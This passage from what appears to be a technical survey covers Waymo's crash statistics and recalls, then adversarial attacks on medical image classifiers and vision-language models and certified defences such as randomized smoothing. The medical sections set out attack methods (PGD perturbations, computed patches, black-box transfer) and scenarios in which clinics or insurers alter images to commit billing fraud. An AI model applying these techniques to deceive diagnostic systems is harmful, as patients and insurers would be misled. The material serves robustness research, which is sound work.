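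$$0.2B\ \ge\ 1.645\sqrt{0.8B}\quad\Rightarrow\quad B\ \ge\ 54$$

At the human rate, 54 deaths correspond to 5 billion miles, the figure that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes to RAND. At that distance, a fleet that is 20% safer has only about an even chance of passing, because its death count is as likely to be above the expected value as below it. An 80% chance of passing takes about 11 billion miles. Ghalan and colleagues cite a similar calculation for a safer road with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, where showing a reduction would take 6.62 billion test kilometres.

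*Automated Driving System Safety* criticises such estimates for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is minor with 54 deaths but serious with three. Detecting a large improvement takes far fewer miles than detecting a small one, and differences in common kinds of crash also take far fewer miles to detect than differences in rare ones. There can therefore be solid evidence about a fleet's effect on injuries long before there is any about deaths.

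### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes regularly updated crash statistics. The figures available in December 2026 run through June, when its cars had driven a total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
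|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffers a serious injury or dies | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Someone reports any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. Both rates are based on the number of vehicles involved in crashes, whoever was at fault. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's vehicle-based rate with human crashes per mile makes Waymo's relative crash rate look 1.8 times as high as it is.

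The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. Waymo uses police reports to decide which crashes were serious, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

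Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is still 0.35 per million miles, or 1.6 times the human rate there. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, but over 67.1 million miles, which lowers the upper bound to about 30% of the human rate.

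The size of the reduction also depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 expected. The 88 rear-end crashes make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so its figures can't show how many of these were other drivers running into a Waymo.

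### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's own staff did this analysis, using the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and four other Waymo researchers. Waymo publishes the data behind its figures so that outsiders can repeat the calculation, but they have to take the mileage on trust. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report their crashes to the regulator but not their miles. The institute still concluded that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

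NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Random variation over the miles driven gives a range of only 79% to 85%, so the choice of correction affects the result more than chance does. Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily put a confidence interval on the correction, and that reporting may differ between cities. It doesn't correct the human rates for serious crashes or crashes that deploy airbags, which probably understates its cars' advantage.

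Another complaint is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. The age of the cars explains little of the difference in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. But both comparisons still include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show that a Waymo is safer than a careful driver.

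Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's injury rate can also be lower because its taxis have nobody inside to injure on the way to a passenger. Waymo responds, fairly convincingly, that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes.

Crash counts leave out some harms. The Verge's article on Waymo's 170 million miles (2026) describes how a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. Waymo says its figures include any crash in which someone hits a stopped Waymo, but this doesn't account for the delay to the ambulance.

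Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it gives no separate figure for them. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, compared against a national death rate that includes freeways.

### Stopped school buses

While the fleet was driving the miles behind these averages, all its driverless cars acquired the same fault. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped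 for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

Waymo dates the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus to 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so the fault added nothing to any of the crash rates.

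Waymo believed the update was sufficient. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes when it spoke to CBS News for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 by mid-January, the latest on 12 January, after the update and the recall.

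That incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

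In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software update was an adequate remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March. NHTSA hasn't found that the update failed. Some of the later incidents may be errors by remote assistants, like the one in January, which a change to the driving software wouldn't necessarily prevent.

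Other recalls followed in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Another NHTSA recall notice concerns cars that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. California ordered Waymo off its freeways on 17 November after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo issued two recalls days later, as described in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and were issued because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for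 police hand signals. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a result, so even a perfect safety record in that comparison would not have shown how the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

### New software, new cities and attackers

The rule of three assumes that *p* stays the same from trial to trial, but a new software release can change it suddenly, as the release of August 2025 did. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that smaller groups would give weaker statistics and that safety researchers often pool different manufacturers' systems. Pooling lets Waymo estimate the overall effect of its service, which is the question it set out to answer, but can't show that this month's software is as good as last month's.

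Waymo could show quite quickly that a new software release is no worse than human drivers. Humans have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so the release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one, and the fleet covers millions of miles a week. Showing that the release hasn't made the fleet more dangerous would take much longer, and the safer the fleet already is, the longer it takes. The fleet has had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. To rule out a doubling of that rate, the release would have to drive 136 million miles without a serious crash, which is half the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

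New places raise the same problem. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports growth in Nashville, Orlando and San Diego, none of which appears in the mileage figures. Human drivers' injury crash rates differ by a factor of more than three between Phoenix and San Francisco, so one city's record doesn't reliably predict another's. The five cities in the data also rarely get snow, so the fleet's record includes little driving in it. The vehicles change too. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Waymo opened a new type of van to all riders in August, after the published data end.

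Mileage offers almost no assurance against an attacker. The printed images that made production cars display false signs would appear in a fleet's record only if someone put one up beside the road. An attacker who knows about an input that occurs once in a trillion miles of ordinary traffic can use it every day, even though it has almost no effect on the fleet's crash rate.

### Simulating rare events

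Developers use simulation to reach events that a fleet would hardly ever meet. The usual statistical method is importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If *P* is the distribution of situations on the road and *Q* the one in the simulator, the estimated failure rate from *N* runs is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\ \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

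Suppose one pedestrian crossing in a million on the road is "late", meaning the pedestrian steps out less than a second ahead of the car. The simulator makes half of its crossings late, so each late run gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths. In 10,000 runs, 200 of the 5,000 late crossings end in a collision, and none of the ordinary ones do. The estimated collision rate is 200 × 0.000002/10,000, or one in 25 million crossings. Plain simulation would need 25 million runs to produce an average of one collision.

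The reduction in testing depends on knowing where the failures are. The 5,000 ordinary crossings produced no collisions, but by the rule of three their collision rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, which is 15,000 times the final estimate. The engineers therefore have to assume that ordinary crossings are safe, and a fault like the one with school buses would make that assumption false. They also need a reliable source for the one-in-a-million frequency of late crossings, because if late crossings are three times as common, so are collisions. Finally, the simulated cameras, pedestrians and brakes have to behave like real ones.

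Waymo has used simulation to make up for its lack of evidence on deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid the mistakes that kill people today, but a set of human crashes can't include mistakes that only the software would make.

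### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Developers use it to justify extending their confidence in one release to the next. Waymo checks every candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and its operations, and explains in its safety case why passing them means an "absence of unreasonable risk". After release, crash statistics provide a check on this process. Waymo argues that good results make it more credible that the process will work in new areas.

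Such an argument can reduce the number of miles needed to test a new release. Suppose that, before release, the safety case justifies 90% confidence that the software's serious crash rate equals the fleet's past rate, and leaves a 10% chance that it is as bad as the human rate. By Bayes' rule, fewer than 4 million miles without a serious crash would raise the 90% to 95%. Without that initial confidence, it would take 14 million such miles to rule out the human rate with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The saving comes entirely from the initial 90%, which those miles did not help establish. The calculation also assumes that the release has one of these two crash rates, but it could be worse than both.

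The initial confidence rests on a list of hazards and tests for each one, so a hazard missing from the list weakens it without anyone noticing. Ghalan and colleagues argue that unexpected physical conditions occur in the very situations that developers assume their statistical safety case covers. The August 2025 release went through Waymo's process and still had the school-bus fault. One miss doesn't discredit a process that may have caught many other faults, but it makes an initial confidence of 90% harder to defend for the next release.

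### Hazards that nobody listed

Driving on public roads can reveal hazards that nobody anticipated, which is its advantage over simulation, safety cases and proofs. To prove that a car remains stopped for a school bus, an engineer would have to write that rule as a specification and define a set of camera images that contain a bus with its stop arm out. Even then, a proof about the network would cover only the network's output, and not a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan. Driving the fleet on public roads tests the cameras, software, brakes, maps and remote staff together, among people who break traffic rules. Waymo's monitoring detected the first school-bus case within about a week of the faulty software's wide release, although no crash had drawn attention to it.

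The public bears the risk of this kind of testing, though. In one of the Austin cases Claims Journal describes, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

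## Diagnostic image classification: certificates by adding noise

In medicine, an attacker may be the person who takes the image, since a clinic that is paid to treat a disease can profit from a false positive. Research on the robustness of diagnostic networks began with this threat. Most of these networks are far too large for the verifiers that handle ACAS Xu, so researchers who wanted certificates turned to randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to copies of the image and counts how often the network predicts each class.

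### Attacks on three diagnostic networks

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, attacked networks they had trained for three tasks: checking retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral, checking chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and telling melanoma from harmless moles in close-up photographs of skin. Each network was a ResNet-50, a standard design for everyday photographs, further trained on public medical images.

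They ran PGD for 20 steps and let it change each pixel value by at most 0.02, or about five brightness levels out of 255. They also computed conspicuous patches, each meant to work on any image, and compared them with patches made from real images of the target class. To simulate a black-box attack, in which the attacker can't see the network's weights, they computed the attack on a separately trained network of the same design and then tried it on the original.

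| Pictures | Retina: accuracy | Chest X-ray: accuracy | Skin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

Under white-box PGD, the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%, so a doctor who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning. The black-box attacker still knew the network's design, which Finlayson and colleagues consider realistic because most successful medical classifiers start from the same few ImageNet networks.

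Accuracy can also hide damage. The patches from real images barely changed accuracy on chest X-rays, but the chance that the network ranked a random diseased X-ray above a random healthy one fell from 94% to 54%. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy probably held up because most of the test X-rays were healthy.

### The money behind a diagnosis

A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argued that people in American health care already have a motive for such attacks. Insurers there decide billions of claims a year, and many providers upcode, billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. A dishonest clinic could submit pictures of another patient's melanoma, but the insurer could catch this because retinas, X-rays and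 skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Adversarial noise would avoid this check because it leaves the patient's own features in place. The clinic could also limit itself to borderline moles, on which experts disagree, so even a human review would prove little.

Insurers also have a motive to alter images. If an insurer had to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier detected diabetic eye disease, it could alter mildly positive images so that the classifier labeled them negative. A drug company could do the same to patients' post-treatment scans in a trial.

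These scenarios all require a classifier that decides who gets money, and a clinic can already upcode without altering an image. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found an attack of this kind in health care. The attacks described below, published in 2025 and 2026, took place in the laboratory, so they aren't real cases either. But a real attack could easily go unnoticed, because a doctor wouldn't see any sign of it.

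The article proposes an inexpensive defence in which the imaging device computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, at the moment of capture. Any later change to the file produces a different hash, so this would expose added noise without any change to the network. It wouldn't expose a patch on the camera lens or a clinic that photographs a mole at whatever angle fools the network. The article calls the latter practice a possible ethical grey zone because a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

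### Whether medical images are easier to attack

The 0% results can't settle this question, because conventional networks for natural images also fall to 0%, as Zhang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. A fair comparison has to measure how small a change is enough to fool each network. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) reports that medical networks can be fooled with smaller changes than networks trained on natural images, but that simple detectors recognise most of the altered medical images. Detectors are a doubtful defence, though, since Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods by 2017.

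According to *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, most medical studies reuse networks that were designed for natural images and have more parameters than medical images need, which may make them lose more accuracy under attack. Hospitals also take images in standard positions and at standard exposures, so an attack on a chest X-ray has to work in only one view, rather than from many distances and angles like a sticker on a stop sign.

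Newer systems include vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) used PGD to attack several of these models on multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of medical image.

| Model | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, a medical model | 68.8% | 54.4% |
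| Qwen3-VL-4B after training on medical questions | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| The same with adversarial training | 92.8% | 82.3% |

Medical training raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on unaltered pictures but lowered it by 33 under attack, so the most accurate model was also the most vulnerable. If each question has four options, 26% is about what guessing would score. PGD reduced the accuracy of Finlayson's classifiers to zero, which suggests that a stronger attack could lower this model's score further. The 82.3% is also an upper bound, because Pramana and colleagues tested only PGD.

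In *When Background Matters* (2026), Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues describe a black-box attack that misleads various vision-language models across six kinds of medical image. They designed it to produce wrong but clinically plausible diagnoses, which a doctor is less likely to question than absurd ones.

### Randomized smoothing

Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed smoothing as a defence with a proof, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the method can justify. It replaces the network *f* with a smoothed classifier *g*. For a picture *x*, *g* returns the class that *f* gives most often when every pixel value receives its own random noise *η*, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*:

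$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_{\eta}\bigl[f(x+\eta)=c\bigr],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the program estimates them:

1. Run the network on a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common class.
2. Run it on a large new batch, such as 100,000, and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound *p* on the true probability of the class, with 99.9% confidence.
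4. If *p* is above ½, certify the class within the L2 radius below. Otherwise abstain.

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.5) = 0 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The simplified radius formula given here assumes that one rival class receives all the remaining votes. The full formula also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's probability and can give a larger radius.

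Suppose a network labels 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies of a mole image "benign", where the noise has *σ* = 0.25. The lower bound *p* is then 0.99, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The proof asks how much harm a change *δ* to the picture could do. The change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the distance ‖*δ*‖. Among all networks that give the right answer with probability *p* before the move, the least favourable one separates the two answers with a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*. Even for that network, the probability after the move is

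$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the mole, a change of size 0.3 can lower the probability from 99% to 87% at worst. At size 0.58, the lower limit reaches 50%, and the majority vote could change. The argument covers every possible network, so the only information it requires about this one is its votes.

The guarantee covers every perturbation smaller than *R*, including any that an attacker computes with full knowledge of the network. The only randomness is in the noise draws that the program used to estimate *p*. At a 99.9% confidence level, the program has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer can change.

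Although random sampling usually misses the worst case, it can support a worst-case guarantee here because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier *g*. The original network *f* may still fail on a picture very close to the original picture of the mole, but the noisy copies of the two pictures largely overlap, so the majority vote stays the same. A hospital therefore has to use *g* in practice and can't certify the network once and then run it without noise.

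A hospital can also certify a picture that someone may already have altered, which PatchCleanser can't do. If the certified radius around the received picture is 0.58 and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the original lies within the radius and gets the same label.

An attacker can still make the classifier abstain, and a doctor would then have to read the picture. A change just inside the radius may leave the right class with barely more than half the votes, which is too close to settle with a limited number of samples. Abstentions are less common on ordinary pictures. With *σ* = 0.25 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got abstentions on 12% of pictures with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000.

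### What a larger radius costs

The number of samples limits the radius even if the network never errs. If all *n* noisy copies get the same label, the best lower bound at 99.9% confidence is the *p* for which such a run would have a chance of only 0.1%:

$$p^{\,n}=0.001\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.001^{1/n}$$

For *n* = 100,000, *p* is 0.99993 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is 3.8, so the radius can't exceed 3.8*σ*, or 0.95 when *σ* is 0.25. A radius of 4*σ* takes about 218,000 agreeing samples, and 5*σ* takes about 24 million.

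The practical way to get a larger radius is therefore to add more noise, but this hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on ImageNet, using networks they had trained on noisy pictures.

| Noise *σ* | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | L2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
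| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A conventional ImageNet network classifies about 76% of unaltered pictures correctly. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is about nine percentage points lower for the smallest radius in the table and 32 points lower for the largest. Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics processor, while an answer without a certificate needed 100 samples and took 0.15 seconds.

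Even these radii are small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.58 evenly over them, each changes by 0.58/√150,528 = 0.0015, or 0.4 of a brightness level. Changing every number by the 0.02 that Finlayson's PGD attack allowed would move the picture a distance of 7.8. To certify that distance with 100,000 samples, a developer would need *σ* to be at least 2, so the typical noise on a pixel would be at least twice the range from black to white. Smoothing may still resist such attacks in practice, but without a guarantee.

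Higher resolution doesn't solve the problem. An image with four times as many pixels along each side tolerates about four times as much noise, because averaging each block of 16 pixels cancels most of it. The certified radius therefore grows fourfold too. But changing every pixel by one brightness level also produces four times the L2 distance, because there are 16 times as many pixels.

Noise may do more harm to diagnostic images than to photographs of dogs and cars. With *σ* = 0.25, the noise on a pixel is typically about 64 brightness levels. The early signs of diabetic eye disease include dots a few pixels wide, and a collapsed lung can show up as one thin line. The noise could hide either, even if the rest of the image remained recognisable. The ImageNet accuracies therefore probably overestimate accuracy on such tasks.

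Computing time is a further problem for vision-language models. If a model took one second to answer a question, answering it for 100,000 noisy copies of an image would take about 28 hours. Pramana and colleagues describe a smoothed version of their model with an L2 certificate, but they report results only for attacks and call certification at the scale of real medical workloads an open problem.

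### Networks whose weights are uncertain

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, certify medical images without sampling noise. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from these distributions. Developers hope the spread of outputs will show when a prediction is uncertain.

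Wicker and colleagues bound two quantities for a perturbation set *T*. Decision robustness concerns the averaged prediction, which has to stay correct for every picture in *T*. The other, which they call probabilistic robustness, is

$$P_{\text{safe}}=\Pr_{w}\bigl[\,f_w(x')\text{ is correct for every }x'\in T\,\bigr]$$

This probability is over the weights *w*, so a value of 0.8 means that a randomly drawn network has an 80% chance of withstanding every perturbation in *T*. Zhang and colleagues instead use the term "probabilistic robustness" for a probability over the perturbations.

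To find a lower bound, the program draws a set of weights and puts a small box around it. It then applies interval bound propagation to the ranges of the inputs and the weights together. If every possible output is correct, it adds the probability of that box to the total. It repeats this with more boxes that don't overlap. Any weights it hasn't examined count as unsafe, so the total is certain to be a lower bound.

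The extra ranges make the bounds looser. If an input between 0.4 and 0.6 is multiplied by a weight of exactly 1, the product stays between 0.4 and 0.6, but if the weight can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the product ranges from 0.36 to 0.66. The boxes also have to be wide. For a single box to contain half the probability in a network with 1,000 independent weights, it must contain each weight with probability 0.5<sup>1/1000</sup> ≈ 0.9993, so it has to extend 3.4 standard deviations either side of each weight's average.

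Wicker and colleagues tested the method on three of the applications where robustness matters most. For aircraft collision avoidance, they needed only a single box to prove a *P*<sub>safe</sub> of about 0.8 for a network with one layer of 125 units. For pneumonia, they used chest X-rays at several resolutions. The bounds on decision robustness weakened as the resolution rose. They were still useful at 128 by 128 pixels but too weak to prove anything at 224 by 224. For traffic signs, they obtained useful guarantees for a network that distinguished three kinds of sign with 96% accuracy, but only for changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, a quarter of one brightness level. These networks had also undergone robust training.

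The same method can prove that a network's confidence stays low. Wicker and colleagues gave the pneumonia network pictures of clothes and handwritten digits and proved for some of them that no small change to the picture could raise the probability of either diagnosis to 80% or more. A hospital could use such a proof as evidence that the network won't confidently diagnose a picture that isn't a chest X-ray, but a proof about digits is little evidence of how, for example, a network trained on adults would classify a child's X-ray.

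### Certifying the confidence score

A doctor may act differently on a diagnosis with 95% confidence than on one with 60%. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that diagnoses given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. An attacker could change the confidence without changing the diagnosis, and a certificate that guarantees only the diagnosis wouldn't rule this out.

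Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit the damage. They sort pictures into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%. In bin *k*, the miscalibration is the gap between the average confidence *P<sub>k</sub>* and the share of correct answers *A<sub>k</sub>*. For any perturbation *δ* of L2 size up to *R*, they state that

$$|A_k(\delta)-P_k(\delta)|\ \le\ \widehat{\mathrm{Cal}}_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}}+L_kR$$

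The first term is the gap measured on unaltered pictures. The second allows for sampling error with *m<sub>k</sub>* pictures and *α* = 5%. The third is the steepest slope of the confidence score at any picture in the bin, multiplied by the radius. With a measured gap of 0.03, 200 pictures, a slope of 1 and a radius of 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.096 + 0.1, or about 23 percentage points.

This is not a strict proof, because the method measures the slope only at the pictures themselves, and a score that is flat at a picture can become steep a short distance away. The second term also covers only chance variation in the sample, although an attack can lower accuracy directly. In bins above 50% confidence, this couldn't happen if the measured slope were correct, because the label can't change while one class keeps more than half the probability. In lower bins, an attack could flip many labels,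 and the bound doesn't account for this. Fillioux and colleagues also use one sampling term for all bins, because some bins contain very few pictures.

CalCErt's bound was tested with noise and four attacks on 11 collections from MedMNIST, a set of small medical images, at a radius of 0.1. On the eight collections where the training and test images were alike, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins. Two simpler methods, which use the miscalibration measured on perturbed images as the bound, gave bounds that held in less than half of the bins. CalCErt's bound still failed in up to 10% of bins, more than the 5% that its sampling term allows, and a stronger attack might cause other failures.

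The bounds are also loose. For the two smaller networks, the bound differed from the measured miscalibration by 32 to 50 percentage points on average. A doctor learns little from knowing only that "90% confident" might mean 50%. Results were much worse on the other three collections, where the test images differed from the training images. With a ResNet-18 network, the bound held in only 23% of bins under PGD.

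### Rotation, contrast and a new scanner

Most hospitals will meet ordinary variation, such as a slightly askew patient, a change in exposure or a new scanner, far more often than an attacker. An L2 radius covers almost none of this variation. Brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale X-ray by one level moves the image by 224/255 = 0.88 in L2 distance, which is outside a certified radius of 0.58. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, raising the contrast by 10% moves the image by 5.6.

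Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, points out that such changes are large in pixel distance but depend on only a few numbers, such as an angle. Smoothing can therefore add noise to the angle. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, rotate the picture by many random angles, take the majority answer and certify a range of angles with the same formula. If the angles have a standard deviation of 30 degrees and the top class has a probability of at least 90%, the certificate covers rotations of up to 30 × 1.28 ≈ 38 degrees in either direction.

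The formula requires that rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives the same picture as rotating by 30. This is only approximately true of digital pictures, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels to fit the grid. Fischer and colleagues estimate the largest L2 error that this blending causes and put a second smoothed classifier inside the first to tolerate it. On CIFAR-10, with noise of *σ* = 0.25, the inner classifier needed a radius of 0.77, or 3.1*σ*. At the confidence they chose, 2,000 samples would have given a radius of at most 2.7*σ*, even if they all agreed, so they used 10,000 for every rotated copy.

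| Pictures | Conventional network | Network prepared for smoothing | Smoothed, with a certificate | Median certified angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 99% | 97% | 45° |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 72% | 56% | 25° |
| ImageNet | 76% | 32% | 23% | 16° |

The first three columns of figures are accuracies. Most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet occurs before certification, because heavy noise and the blurring used to reduce the blending error make the images harder to classify.

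On an easier version of ImageNet with ten classes, Fischer and colleagues report a provable accuracy of 73% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. But a quarter of the certified angles were about 12 degrees or less, so not all of the 73% can be certified for the full range. If those angles belong to the correctly classified pictures, the share certified up to 30 degrees is between 37% and 55%. To save computing time, the researchers estimated the blending error on both ImageNet collections from ten random rotations per picture instead of bounding it for all rotations. They state that these certificates therefore formally hold only against random rotations.

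If accuracy matters more than proof, a developer can leave out the inner classifier. Fischer and colleagues tried this with conventional networks and attacked each picture with the worst of 100 random rotations. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 56% without smoothing and stayed at 76% with it. This robustness is only empirical, but it may be the better choice for a clinic that worries about badly aligned pictures. The range of angles would depend on the task. Chest X-rays are nearly upright, so a few degrees might be enough, but a picture of a mole can have any orientation, so the range might need to cover every angle.

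Brightness and contrast are easier to certify than rotation. Adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3, provided no pixel reaches pure black or white, so the certificate doesn't have to account for blending error. Weber extends smoothing to brightness, contrast, blur, scaling, and some combinations of them.

This approach doesn't cover a new scanner, because a few numbers can't describe how its pictures differ from the old ones. The new scanner may sharpen edges differently, produce noise with a different texture and serve a different group of patients. Weber also derives a bound on the average error for any population of pictures within a stated distance of the original one. The distance depends on how much the two populations overlap. If a program can reliably identify which scanner took a picture, the populations hardly overlap, and the bound is too weak to use even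 when the difference has no medical importance. A hospital would learn more by testing the network on a few hundred diagnosed cases from the new scanner, which gives statistical assurance for that scanner and its patients.

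## Organ segmentation: guarantees over sampled perturbations

A segmentation network labels every pixel of a scan, for example as lung or background, rather than giving one answer for the whole scan as a diagnostic classifier does. The labels trace the outline of an organ, which doctors use to measure organs and to aim radiation at tumours. Driverless cars use the same kind of network to separate road from pavement and people from buildings.

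### One certificate for 262,144 pixels

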